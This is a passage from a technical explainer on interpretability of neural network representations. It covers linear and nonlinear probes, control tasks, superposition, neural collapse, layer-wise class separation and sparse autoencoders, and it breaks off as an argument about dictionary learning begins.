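The best linear probe for XOR on (x₁, x₂) outputs a probability of 1/2 for every input, which is no better than ignoring the input, so the usable information is 0 bits. On (h₁, h₂), a linear probe can get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. The layer has created usable information without increasing the total information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but other readers can use almost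 none of it.

The amount depends on V, and for a neural network the natural choice of V would be whatever the next layer can compute. According to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), many neuroscientists use only linear readouts for this reason. But most layers in a language model apply nonlinear functions, so a linear probe can underestimate what the next layer can use.

### Telling superposition from a missing computation

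Superposition can also make a linear probe do worse than a nonlinear one, as it did for two rare features stored in one dimension. This gap is the usual test for superposition, but XOR produces it too, without any overlapping directions.

A linear probe can read the inputs to an XOR perfectly, but in superposition it has trouble reading the stored features themselves, and its error depends on which other features are active. This difference distinguishes the two conditions, but researchers often can't check for it because they don't know the inputs or the other features. The absence of a gap also proves little, because a linear probe with a cutoff can detect a rare feature almost perfectly even when its R² is poor.

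The Othello example from earlier shows how easily one can misread a gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% for the same network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7% error at the seventh layer, but stayed above 25% on the random network. The network had clearly learned about the board, and Li and colleagues concluded that it did not represent the board in a simple linear form.

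But linear probes do succeed with the labels "mine" and "theirs", which Neel Nanda introduced later, according to *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025). The original labels failed because they depend on an XOR of two facts, which the network had no need to compute. A piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if neither is true. A layer could represent both of those facts along perpendicular directions, and a linear probe for "black" would still fail.

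### Probes that do the work themselves

A nonlinear probe could also have computed the concept on its own. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that when a probe is powerful enough to approximate any function, a high score may come from the probe's own computation and provide little information about the representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks mentioned earlier as a check. Their main concept was part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. Nothing about language helps to predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

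On the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two layers that combine each word with its context, they found:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

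Control tasks can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and the word itself is a strong clue to its part of speech. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may therefore reflect word identity. Even an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

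Control tasks have since revealed false positives. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe for an object's colour included the right answer in its top ten predictions 82 to 88% of the time across six language models. It did so 88 to 99% of the time on the control task, so the first result was not evidence that the models represented colour.

But a high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a representation may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. Its method, which queries the model through learned prompts, scored 74% on randomly assigned tags, even though other tests indicated that the method had little ability to learn the task by itself. A layer that represents word identity clearly is enough to make the random tags easier to learn.

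### Information at other positions

In the sentence "The film was not good", the first vector for "good" is the same as in a sentence of praise. The layer encodes the negation only in the vector for "not", so no probe on the vector for "good", however powerful, can detect it.

Attention in a later layer can copy information from the vector for "not" into the vector for "good". A probe on the "good" vector alone then succeeds, even though the layer as a whole has gained no information.

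Even after attention has put the relevant information into one vector, the network may still need a nonlinear step to combine it. For example, whether a phrase is favourable depends on both the adjective and whether it is negated: "good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "bad" and "not good" are not. This is another case of XOR, so it needs the nonlinear step. A probe for "favourable" could therefore fail at one layer because the two facts are not yet in the same vector, and at the next because the network has not yet combined them.

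The test is to fit a probe to all positions at once. If it finds the concept and a probe on the single vector doesn't, the information has not yet moved into that vector. However, joining 100 vectors of 1,000 numbers each gives the probe 100,000 inputs, which makes memorising easy. Averaging the vectors avoids this problem but can lose the order of the words. If the initial word vectors contain no information about position, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. A nonlinear probe on all positions can also combine facts that the network never combines.

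### Correlated concepts

Age and disease are often correlated in medical data. Suppose a dataset has 50 older patients, of whom 40 are ill, and 50 younger ones, of whom 10 are ill. A probe that reads only age, answering "ill" for every older patient and "healthy" for every younger one, is right 80% of the time. Its score would rise at any layer where age becomes easier to read, even if illness does not.

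Balanced data reveals this, because the same probe is right half the time when each of the four groups has 25 patients. Retraining on the balanced data then helps show whether the problem lies in the probe or the layer. If a new probe predicts illness well, the layer had separate information about illness and the original probe failed to use it. If the layer stores only the sum of the two features, as the toy models in the previous section did when correlated features had too little room, no retraining can fully separate them. The best accuracy for illness is then 75%, because a sum of 1 could mean either illness alone or age alone.

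Balancing works only for the correlates that somebody thought of and recorded. Leaving out a combination is worse than having too few examples of it. Samuel Marks pointed out that if a probe for v₁ is trained only on inputs where v₂ is 0, then v₁ and "v₁ XOR v₂" have identical labels, and the probe may learn either. The two give opposite answers when v₂ is 1. Marks found that XOR directions are common in language models, so this could happen in practice. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers some reassurance from a toy network in which a linear probe could read both. Reading the XOR needed weights of up to 13.3, compared with at most 4 for v₁, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to learn v₁.

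If balancing isn't practical, a control task can account for the correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the correct answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by using position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any other link between vectors and labels. The real probes scored higher than the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

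### Changing the activations

None of these probes can show which of two correlated concepts the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor measure of how much the model relied on the property.

An intervention can test directly whether a network uses a representation. Li and colleagues changed the Othello network's activations until their nonlinear probe classified one square as flipped, say from white to black, while leaving the rest of the board unchanged. They repeated the edit at every later layer, since attention brings in unaltered information from earlier moves and a change at one layer would probably have been too weak. They then checked whether the network's predicted moves were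 legal on the altered board. The results indicated that the board representation does affect the output.

Editing an activation vector along one feature's probe vector can change other features too. Consider again the overlapping feature directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose exact probe vectors are (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3). Adding the first feature's direction, (1, 0), to the activation vector raises that feature's reading by 1 and doesn't change the second's. Adding the first feature's probe vector instead raises its reading by about 2.8 and lowers the second's by about 2.2. An experimenter who added the probe vector would see the effects of both changes and might attribute them all to the first feature.

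A failed intervention can mislead researchers too. Hu and colleagues describe self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly compensate for a part that researchers have switched off, so a small effect does not prove that the part was unimportant. The results of activation patching, where researchers copy activations from one run into another, can also depend on how they altered the input and which score they used.

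### Separable but not disentangled

A concept can pass all the tests for linear separability in a layer that is not disentangled. Suppose that a layer has four neurons, each of which is 1 for one group of patients and 0 for the rest:

| Group | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| Young, healthy | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Old, healthy | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Young, ill | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Old, ill | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

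Illness and age are both linearly separable, because h₃ + h₄ is 1 for the ill and 0 for the healthy, and h₂ + h₄ is 1 for the old and 0 for the young. But the direction for illness depends on age. Making a young patient ill changes the vector by (−1, 0, 1, 0), while making an old patient ill changes it by (0, −1, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first change. A probe trained only on young patients could learn h₃ − h₁, which is 0 for every old patient.

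A disentangled layer would need only two neurons, one for age and one for illness. The same change in activations would turn the representation of any healthy patient into that of an ill one, and an illness probe trained on young patients would also work on old ones. But XOR (old or ill but not both) would not be linearly separable in this layer, whereas in the layer with four neurons it is h₂ + h₃. So more concepts can become linearly separable while the representation becomes less disentangled.

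Neuroscientists call a similar arrangement mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to combinations of conditions. Shi and colleagues discuss two results about it. Rigotti and colleagues showed that nonlinear mixing helps linear classification, while Orhan and Ma found that some forms of mixing make it harder to recover the original stimuli. These findings are compatible because classifying combinations and recovering their parts are different tasks.

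*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that a later layer may not be able to combine two concepts easily, even if they have separate coordinates. Suppose the first concept is present when h₁ > 0 and the second when h₂ > 0. Let two inputs with both concepts have the vectors (1, 1) and (7, 7), and two inputs with only one concept have (9, −1) and (−1, 9). The midpoint of each pair is (4, 4), so no line can separate the inputs with both concepts from those with only one.

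The paper's stricter condition requires a linear readout to give each concept's value, 0 or 1, to within ε on every input. The sum of two such readouts is at least 2 − 2ε when both concepts are present and at most 1 + 2ε otherwise. If ε is below 1/4, a cutoff at 1.5 always separates the two cases.

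## Why later layers separate concepts better

Several processes make concepts easier to read in later layers, and most of them would do so even in a network without superposition. Training pushes the last hidden layer to separate the labels. Earlier layers discard differences that don't affect the label, combine simple features into new ones, and use thresholds to remove small errors. Only the thresholding directly involves superposition, because some of the errors it removes come from overlapping directions.

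### What the output layer rewards

The output layer of a classifier is a set of linear readouts. For each class k it computes a score v_k · h + b_k from the last hidden layer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log(probability given to the correct class). With two classes this equals

log(1 + e^(−M)),

where M is the correct class's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.69 at M = 0, 0.13 at M = 2 and 0.007 at M = 5. It never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing M even after the network classifies every training input correctly.

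Once the network classifies every training input correctly, any two classes k and j are linearly separable in the last hidden layer, because (v_k − v_j) · h + b_k − b_j is positive for every training input in class k and negative for every one in class j. Here h is the last hidden layer's output, and v_k and b_k are the output layer's weights and bias for class k. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, prove a related result for two classes and one hidden layer. If the output layer is optimal for the hidden layer, a weight update raises training accuracy exactly when it makes the hidden layer's outputs more linearly separable.

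Separating every pair of classes is easier than separating one class from all the others. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron, h, and the scores of three classes are −h, 1 and h. The second class scores highest when h is between −1 and 1, so the network can classify every input correctly, but no single cutoff on h separates the second class from the other two.

### Neural collapse

Training usually goes further than the loss strictly requires. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that if it continues after the training error has reached zero, the last hidden layer and the output layer approach a very simple geometry, which they called neural collapse. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, list its four properties:

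1. Inputs of the same class come to have nearly the same activation vector.
2. The class means, measured from their common average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
3. The output weights v_k for each class point along that class's mean.
4. The classifier amounts to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(C − 1). Three classes form the triangle from the toy model, and for ten classes the cosine is −0.11. These directions overlap, but the classes don't interfere with each other because each input belongs to only one. Each class is also linearly separable from all the others combined, because the dot product with its mean is large and positive for its own inputs and slightly negative for the rest.

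Collapse makes other concepts harder to read. If all dogs had the same activation vector, no probe could tell brown dogs from black ones. Real networks only approach this state. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that excessive separation can also cause overfitting, because the features that generalise well involve some entanglement between classes.

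Earlier layers show a weaker form of the same geometry. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers across a variety of architectures and datasets, usually more in the deeper layers. Almost all of the reduction in variance within classes happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. Harder tasks seem to need more layers. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) finds that when more of the training labels are wrong, it tends to take more layers before choosing the nearest class mean classifies well.

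*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a preliminary experiment on the order in which layers collapse, using a network with three hidden layers and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the layer before it collapsed later and less. This would be expected if the reward at the output drives the collapse, although the last layer also inherits any collapse in earlier layers.

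Class separation also improves in networks trained without labels, so the reward for separating classes at the output can't fully explain it. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports this improvement in deep belief networks, an older design whose layers learn one after another to model their inputs. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the separation between the ten digits kept improving for tens of layers. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so a network that groups similar images will also bring together the images in most classes.

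### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how much each layer contributes. Their measure, the separation fuzziness, is

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺).

S_w is the covariance of the activation vectors around their class means, and S_b is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used because S_b usually has no inverse. With a single neuron, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. If two equally large classes have means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 4 within each class, D is 4. If a later layer keeps the same means but reduces the variance within each class to 1, D falls to 1.

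After l layers of a trained network, He and Su found that

D_l ≈ ρ^l × D_0,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, so each layer reduces D by about the same percentage. They trained nine fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, using 4, 8 or 20 layers and three training algorithms. The correlation between log D and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger in all nine. In one of the 20-layer networks ρ was 0.818, which halves D about every three and a half layers and leaves about 2% of it after 19.

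The convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG followed the same pattern somewhat less exactly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Residual and densely connected networks also followed it, but only when He and Su counted blocks of layers instead of single layers.

The law has several limits. It describes the training data, and it appears only late in training. Before training, D may even increase with depth. The law disappeared without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's activations to a common mean and spread. Some networks that did well on test data did not follow it. It also did not appear to hold for the language model BERT. He and Su suggest this may be because such models learn features of tokens at each layer rather than features of whole sentences.

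He and Su consider the nonlinearity crucial, since linear maps leave D roughly unchanged. Yet *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that a simpler measure, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them, falls at least geometrically across the layers of networks without any nonlinearity. Gawade and colleagues derive the exact rate at which this ratio falls in such networks. However, the ratio can fall without making any concept easier to read.

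Suppose two equally large classes have means of (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 along each axis. The ratio is (1 + 1)/1 = 2. If the next layer halves the second neuron's activation, the ratio falls to 1.25. This doesn't help a linear probe, which could already ignore the second neuron, and D stays at 1.

The linear theory still helps explain how networks discard variation. Gawade and colleagues assume that all pairs of inputs from the same class share one similarity value, and all pairs from different classes share another. Each layer of N neurons then multiplies the ratio by about 1 − r/N, where r depends on the data and the architecture. In wide networks, the total reduction depends on depth and width only through depth divided by width, so a network twice as wide needs twice as many layers for the same reduction. When the researchers trained such networks with noisy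 gradient descent, the ratio fell more slowly in the first layers and then at the predicted rate.

### Conjunctions and Cover's count

Making a linearly inseparable concept separable requires a nonlinear step. In the XOR example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes a conjunction, since it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A layer that adds such neurons gives its inputs new coordinates. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how much new coordinates can help with separation.

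Cover counted the ways of dividing N points into two labelled groups with a flat boundary. For points in m dimensions that have no special alignment (in a plane, no three on a line), the number is

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose m)].

A straight line can separate the four inputs of XOR into two classes for 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are XOR and its opposite. Adding the AND of the two inputs as a third coordinate gives the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). These no longer lie in one plane, so a plane can separate the classes for all 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16 labellings. For ten points in general position, a linear boundary can separate the classes for 92 of the 1,024 labellings in two dimensions, 512 in four and all of them in nine.

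The extra coordinates have to be nonlinear functions of the old ones. A linear function such as x₁ + x₂ would leave the four points in a plane. The count also includes meaningless labellings as well as meaningful ones, which is why a probe on a very wide layer can memorise random labels. Because the count depends on the number of dimensions, it can't by itself explain why classes keep separating across layers of equal width.

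Depth matters when a concept takes many nonlinear steps in sequence to compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents a standard example, due to Telgarsky, that uses the tent map: T(x) = 2x for x from 0 to 1/2, and 2 − 2x from there to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. Applying it ten times folds the interval from 0 to 1 repeatedly, sending every even multiple of 1/1,024 to 0 and every odd multiple to 1, so a single cutoff separates them. This takes ten layers of two neurons each, while a network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 neurons to produce the resulting function's 1,024 straight pieces. The example proves that a compact deep solution exists, but not that training would find it.

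### Thresholds that remove interference

A ReLU can also protect later layers from interference. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 20 features active at strength 1, the interference in a typical reading was about 0.13. A neuron that computes ReLU(reading − 0.5) outputs zero for an inactive feature unless the interference exceeds 0.5, nearly four times its typical size. If interference follows a bell curve, that happens to about one of the 9,980 inactive features. The next layer receives the 20 active features and about one false alarm instead of 10,000 slightly wrong numbers.

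Small trained networks do something similar. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which a network with fewer neurons than features had to output the absolute value of each feature. When a neuron pushed up the wrong output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* uses the same idea to keep errors from building up with depth. Its design alternates layers that compute with layers that only round the stored values back towards 0 or 1.

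Giving each feature its own threshold would take 10,000 neurons, ten times as many as the layer has dimensions. A network with fewer neurons has to share them between features, both to store the features and to compute with them.

### Computation in superposition

Shi and colleagues describe how a layer can compute far more conjunctions than it has neurons. The design, which also comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up its features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active when at least two are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both feature i and feature j gives a linear readout of whether both are present.

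Suppose there are 1,000 features, each either 0 or 1, and 10,000 neurons. Each neuron has a one in ten chance of being connected to any given feature, so any two features i and j share about 100 neurons. If only i and j are active, all of these shared neurons output 1, and their average is 1. If i is active with an unrelated feature instead, only about a tenth of the shared neurons are also connected to that feature and output 1, so the average is about 0.1. A cutoff at 0.5 distinguishes the two cases. The same 10,000 neurons are used for all 499,500 pairs. The method depends on sparsity, because the average for i and j rises to about 0.5 when i is active with five unrelated features.

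This design computes every possible pair. Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how wide a network must be if it instead has to compute a particular list of conjunctions and put each one in a particular place. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit compared the resources needed to store d′ features with those needed to compute them. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, storing them takes about log d′ dimensions.

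The cost of computing follows from counting the possible tasks. The d′ conjunctions can come in d′! different orders, so the weights must hold about d′ log d′ bits to specify one of them. A fixed number of layers with m × m weights of limited precision holds only about m² bits. The width therefore has to be at least about

m ≈ √(d′ log d′).

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit. Ignoring constant factors, storing a million conjunctions takes about 20 dimensions, while computing them takes about 4,500. A layer of 1,000 neurons could compute only about 100,000 arbitrary new features, though it could store vastly more.

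The limit applies to a network design that must be able to perform every task in the family, so a single task with a regular structure can need far fewer weights. Still, the limit suggests why some concepts can't be computed until later layers. A layer could have enough room to represent a concept but too few weights to compute it along with everything else.

It is less clear that training finds solutions that share neurons in this way. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues found that this network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the target mixed the features linearly, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

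Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a similar network without the mixing. When they used the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the features shared neurons. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Squared error had been enough to produce superposition in the toy model of storage, so computing in superposition may be harder for a network than storing features in it.

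### Testing the superposition account of depth

Superposition could explain why later layers separate concepts better. On this account, early layers represent many sparse, low-level features along overlapping directions. A concept such as "dog" is a combination of these features, and interference between them makes a probe on an early layer less accurate. Later layers compute the concept and represent it along its own direction.

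The claim about crowded early layers is easiest to check at the start of a language model. The embedding table has far more rows than columns, so the token directions must overlap. But each vector represents just one token, so no other token interferes with it. If the rows have similar lengths, the dot product with the row for "bank" is largest for "bank" itself, so a linear probe can identify the word. The probe can't determine which meaning of "bank" applies, but that is because attention has not yet brought in information from the other words, not because the layer is crowded.

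In a vision transformer, if the linear map from a patch to its first vector is invertible, a linear probe on that vector can recover all 768 of the patch's colour values exactly. One can also describe the patch as a sparse sum of more than 768 edges and textures, as sparse coding researchers have done since the 1990s. In that sense the features overlap from the start, but the overlap is a property of images, not a storage scheme the network has learned.

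Interference could spoil the probe, depending on how the concept combines the low-level features. Suppose the same layer has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and "dog" is the sum of nine of them, such as fur and a snout. A probe that adds up the nine directions outputs about 9 when all nine features are present. Each unrelated active feature contributes about √9 × 0.03 = 0.09 with a random sign, so 20 of them contribute about 0.4. The concept is easier to read than any one of its parts because the interference partly cancels. About 2,500 features would have to be active before the interference reached half the signal. Superposition works only when features are sparse, and the interference is then too small to hide a concept like this one.

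If the concept is instead an XOR of low-level features, the missing computation explains the probe's failure without any help from superposition.

Superposition is a better explanation for fine distinctions. A dog and a wolf share most of their features, so a probe that separates them may depend on only one or two. Related features also tend to have directions that lie close together, as Prieto and colleagues found for words, so the interference between them need not be random in sign and may not cancel. A later layer could therefore improve a linear probe for such concepts by moving two directions apart, without computing anything new.

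The strongest evidence that later layers give a concept its own direction comes from the labels a classifier was trained on. Under neural collapse, each class has its own mean activation, and the angles between these means are equal. This does not show that the class directions were crowded in earlier layers, because the same geometry appears in networks with far more neurons than classes.

If early layers fail to separate concepts because they have too few dimensions, wider layers should separate them better. He and Su tried layers of 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons. Networks with 20 neurons per layer did not separate the classes well, which He and Su attribute to the layers being too narrow to pass on the useful features. They note that once a network is wide enough, adding neurons may not help further. Too few dimensions can therefore prevent separation, but it is not clear that this is what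 limits networks of ordinary width. Even if widening a layer improved separation, the extra dimensions might not be the reason, because a wider layer also has more neurons to compute conjunctions.

### Crowding at different depths

Superposition does not necessarily decrease with depth. A later layer can represent "dog" with a clear direction and still hold more features than it has dimensions, though the features differ from those in earlier layers. In a transformer, the residual stream can also carry features forward from earlier layers, so the number of features can grow while the width stays the same.

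The task probably matters too. A classifier with ten classes that reached full neural collapse would need only nine dimensions in its last hidden layer. A language model's last hidden layer has to support scores for tens of thousands of tokens, so there is much less reason to expect the crowding to disappear.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the crowding layer by layer. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction i gets a share p_i of the total activation across many inputs, and the number of effective features is

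F = e^H, with H = −(sum over i of p_i log p_i).

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that each represented 20 known features with 5 neurons. Its values correlated at 0.94 with those calculated from the models' weights. In small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, the measure never rose above 1, probably because the features in these tasks are not sparse. Compressing these transformers further made their performance collapse instead of pushing the measure above 1.

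They then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and fell at the end. MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs. The peak in an early MLP fits the superposition account of depth, but the second rise does not. The height of the peak is also uncertain, because the paper reports 10,000 effective features (about 20 per neuron) in one place and 5,600 in another.

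These numbers depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In a separate test on a small network, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only layers measured with the same settings, and they describe their findings as exploratory. The formula also gives little weight to rare features, which interfere least when stored in superposition. A layer with thousands of rare features and a few common ones could therefore have a low F.

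Training can also change the amount of superposition at a given depth. Bereska and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on photographs altered slightly to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the number of effective features in the early layers and raised it sharply in the later ones. The contrast between early and late layers was weaker in narrower versions of the network.

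## Sparse dictionary learning and the argument that it undoes mixing

A linear probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already labelled. Sparse dictionary learning, the method behind the feature counts for Pythia-70M, needs no labels. It takes activation vectors from one layer and searches for directions, usually more of them than the layer has dimensions, such that every vector is close to a sum of just a few. If the layer holds features in superposition and the method finds their directions, each feature gets its own coordinate in the new description, which would undo the mixing.

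Older methods can't find more directions than a layer has dimensions. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and a layer with m dimensions has at most m of these. As Shi and colleagues note, a larger dictionary only supplies more candidate features. Those candidates may not be the network's own features.

### The method step by step

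1. Run many inputs through the network and record the activation vector h at one layer, for each input or for each token or patch.
2. Learn a dictionary of n directions D₁, …, D_n, each of length 1, with n usually larger than m.
3. Encode each h as a list z of n numbers, most of them zero and none of them negative.
4. Reconstruct the vector as ĥ = c + z₁D₁ + … + z_nD_n, where c is a constant offset.

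*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the same formula, which is the linear representation hypothesis with an offset added. Training looks for the dictionary and codes that minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + 2λ(z₁ + … + z_n).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the code, and λ sets its weight. The factor of 2 only makes later formulas shorter. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the directions ten times longer and the codes ten times smaller, which would reduce the penalty without making the codes sparser.

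Classical sparse coding alternates between two jobs. With the dictionary fixed, it solves an optimisation problem for every h to find the best code. Then it holds the codes fixed and improves the dictionary. Both jobs are expensive, as *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) points out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the solver with a single layer,

z = ReLU(Uh + b),

and trains U, b, D and c together. The entries of z are its latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, the encoder reuses the dictionary directions as the rows of U. This halves the memory and reflects an expectation that the direction that detects a feature should be much the same as the one that represents it.

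### One vector encoded by hand

The triangle from the section on superposition can serve as a dictionary for a layer with two dimensions:

D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), D₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose the first feature is active with value 2 and the second with value 1. Then h = (1.5, 0.87), and a good encoder should return (2, 1, 0).

Even when the dictionary is known, h doesn't determine the code. The three directions add up to zero, so (2 + t, 1 + t, t) gives the same h for every t. If entries can't be negative, t must be at least 0, and the L1 norm is 3 + 3t. The exact code with the smallest L1 norm therefore has t = 0, which is the right answer.

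A solver that minimises the full loss with λ = 0.05 returns (1.9, 0.9, 0). It finds the right features but makes both values slightly too small. This effect, called shrinkage, occurs because slightly smaller values lower the penalty while reducing accuracy only a little.

An SAE whose encoder reuses the dictionary, with b and c set to zero, takes the dot products of h with the three directions. These are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the ReLU turns them into (1.5, 0, 0). The second feature gets an activation of zero because interference from the first cancels it exactly.

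A TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. With k = 2 and the same dot products, it keeps 1.5 and 0 and also misses the second feature.

Matching pursuit works in several steps. It picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that direction's contribution from h, and repeats the search on what is left:

| Step | Direction | Amount added | Code so far | Squared error left |
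|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D₁ | 1.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | D₂ | 0.75 | (1.5, 0.75, 0) | 0.19 |
| 3 | D₁ | 0.38 | (1.88, 0.75, 0) | 0.05 |
| 4 | D₂ | 0.19 | (1.88, 0.94, 0) | 0.01 |

The second feature appears as soon as the algorithm has subtracted the first, and the code approaches (2, 1, 0). Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around this procedure in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE has no separate encoder weights, and its error never increases from one step to the next.

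Other variants try to keep the one-step encoder and repair its faults. A Gated SAE determines whether a latent is active separately from how large it is, and penalises only the first. According to Shi and colleagues, Gated SAEs often needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy, mostly because their directions were better and only in small part because they removed shrinkage. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so a complicated input can use more than a simple one.

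Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead latents, which never activate and so never learn. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die. They kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 by using better initial weights and adding a loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

Squared error can also lead an SAE to use many latents for directions that have little effect on the network, because it weights directions by their variance. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction barely changed the model's output after the first token. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the output and the activations of later layers used two latents for that cluster.

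### What sparsity adds

It is not obvious that any method could find the right directions without labels. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised learning cannot guarantee disentangled factors without assumptions about the model or the data. For any set of independent factors behind a dataset, another set explains the data equally well, but each of its factors depends on all the original ones.

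In the simplest example, h has two coordinates that independently follow the same bell curve, so the data form a round cloud. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that also follow independent bell curves, and the cloud gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes over the other.

When the two factors are sparse, so that usually at most one of them is active, the data form a cross whose arms reveal the original axes. The L1 norm of these points is smaller on the original axes than on rotated ones. For example, the point (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1 on the original axes, but 1.41 on axes rotated by 45 degrees, where each coordinate has a magnitude of about 0.71.

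Dictionary learning needs to assume both linearity and sparsity. Sparsity penalizes most rotations, but it is not enough by itself because the theorem applies to sharply peaked distributions as well as to bell curves. If the network could bend the space as well as rotate it, it could turn the cross into a different shape. Assuming linearity rules out this bending.

With those assumptions the argument for recovery has four premises:

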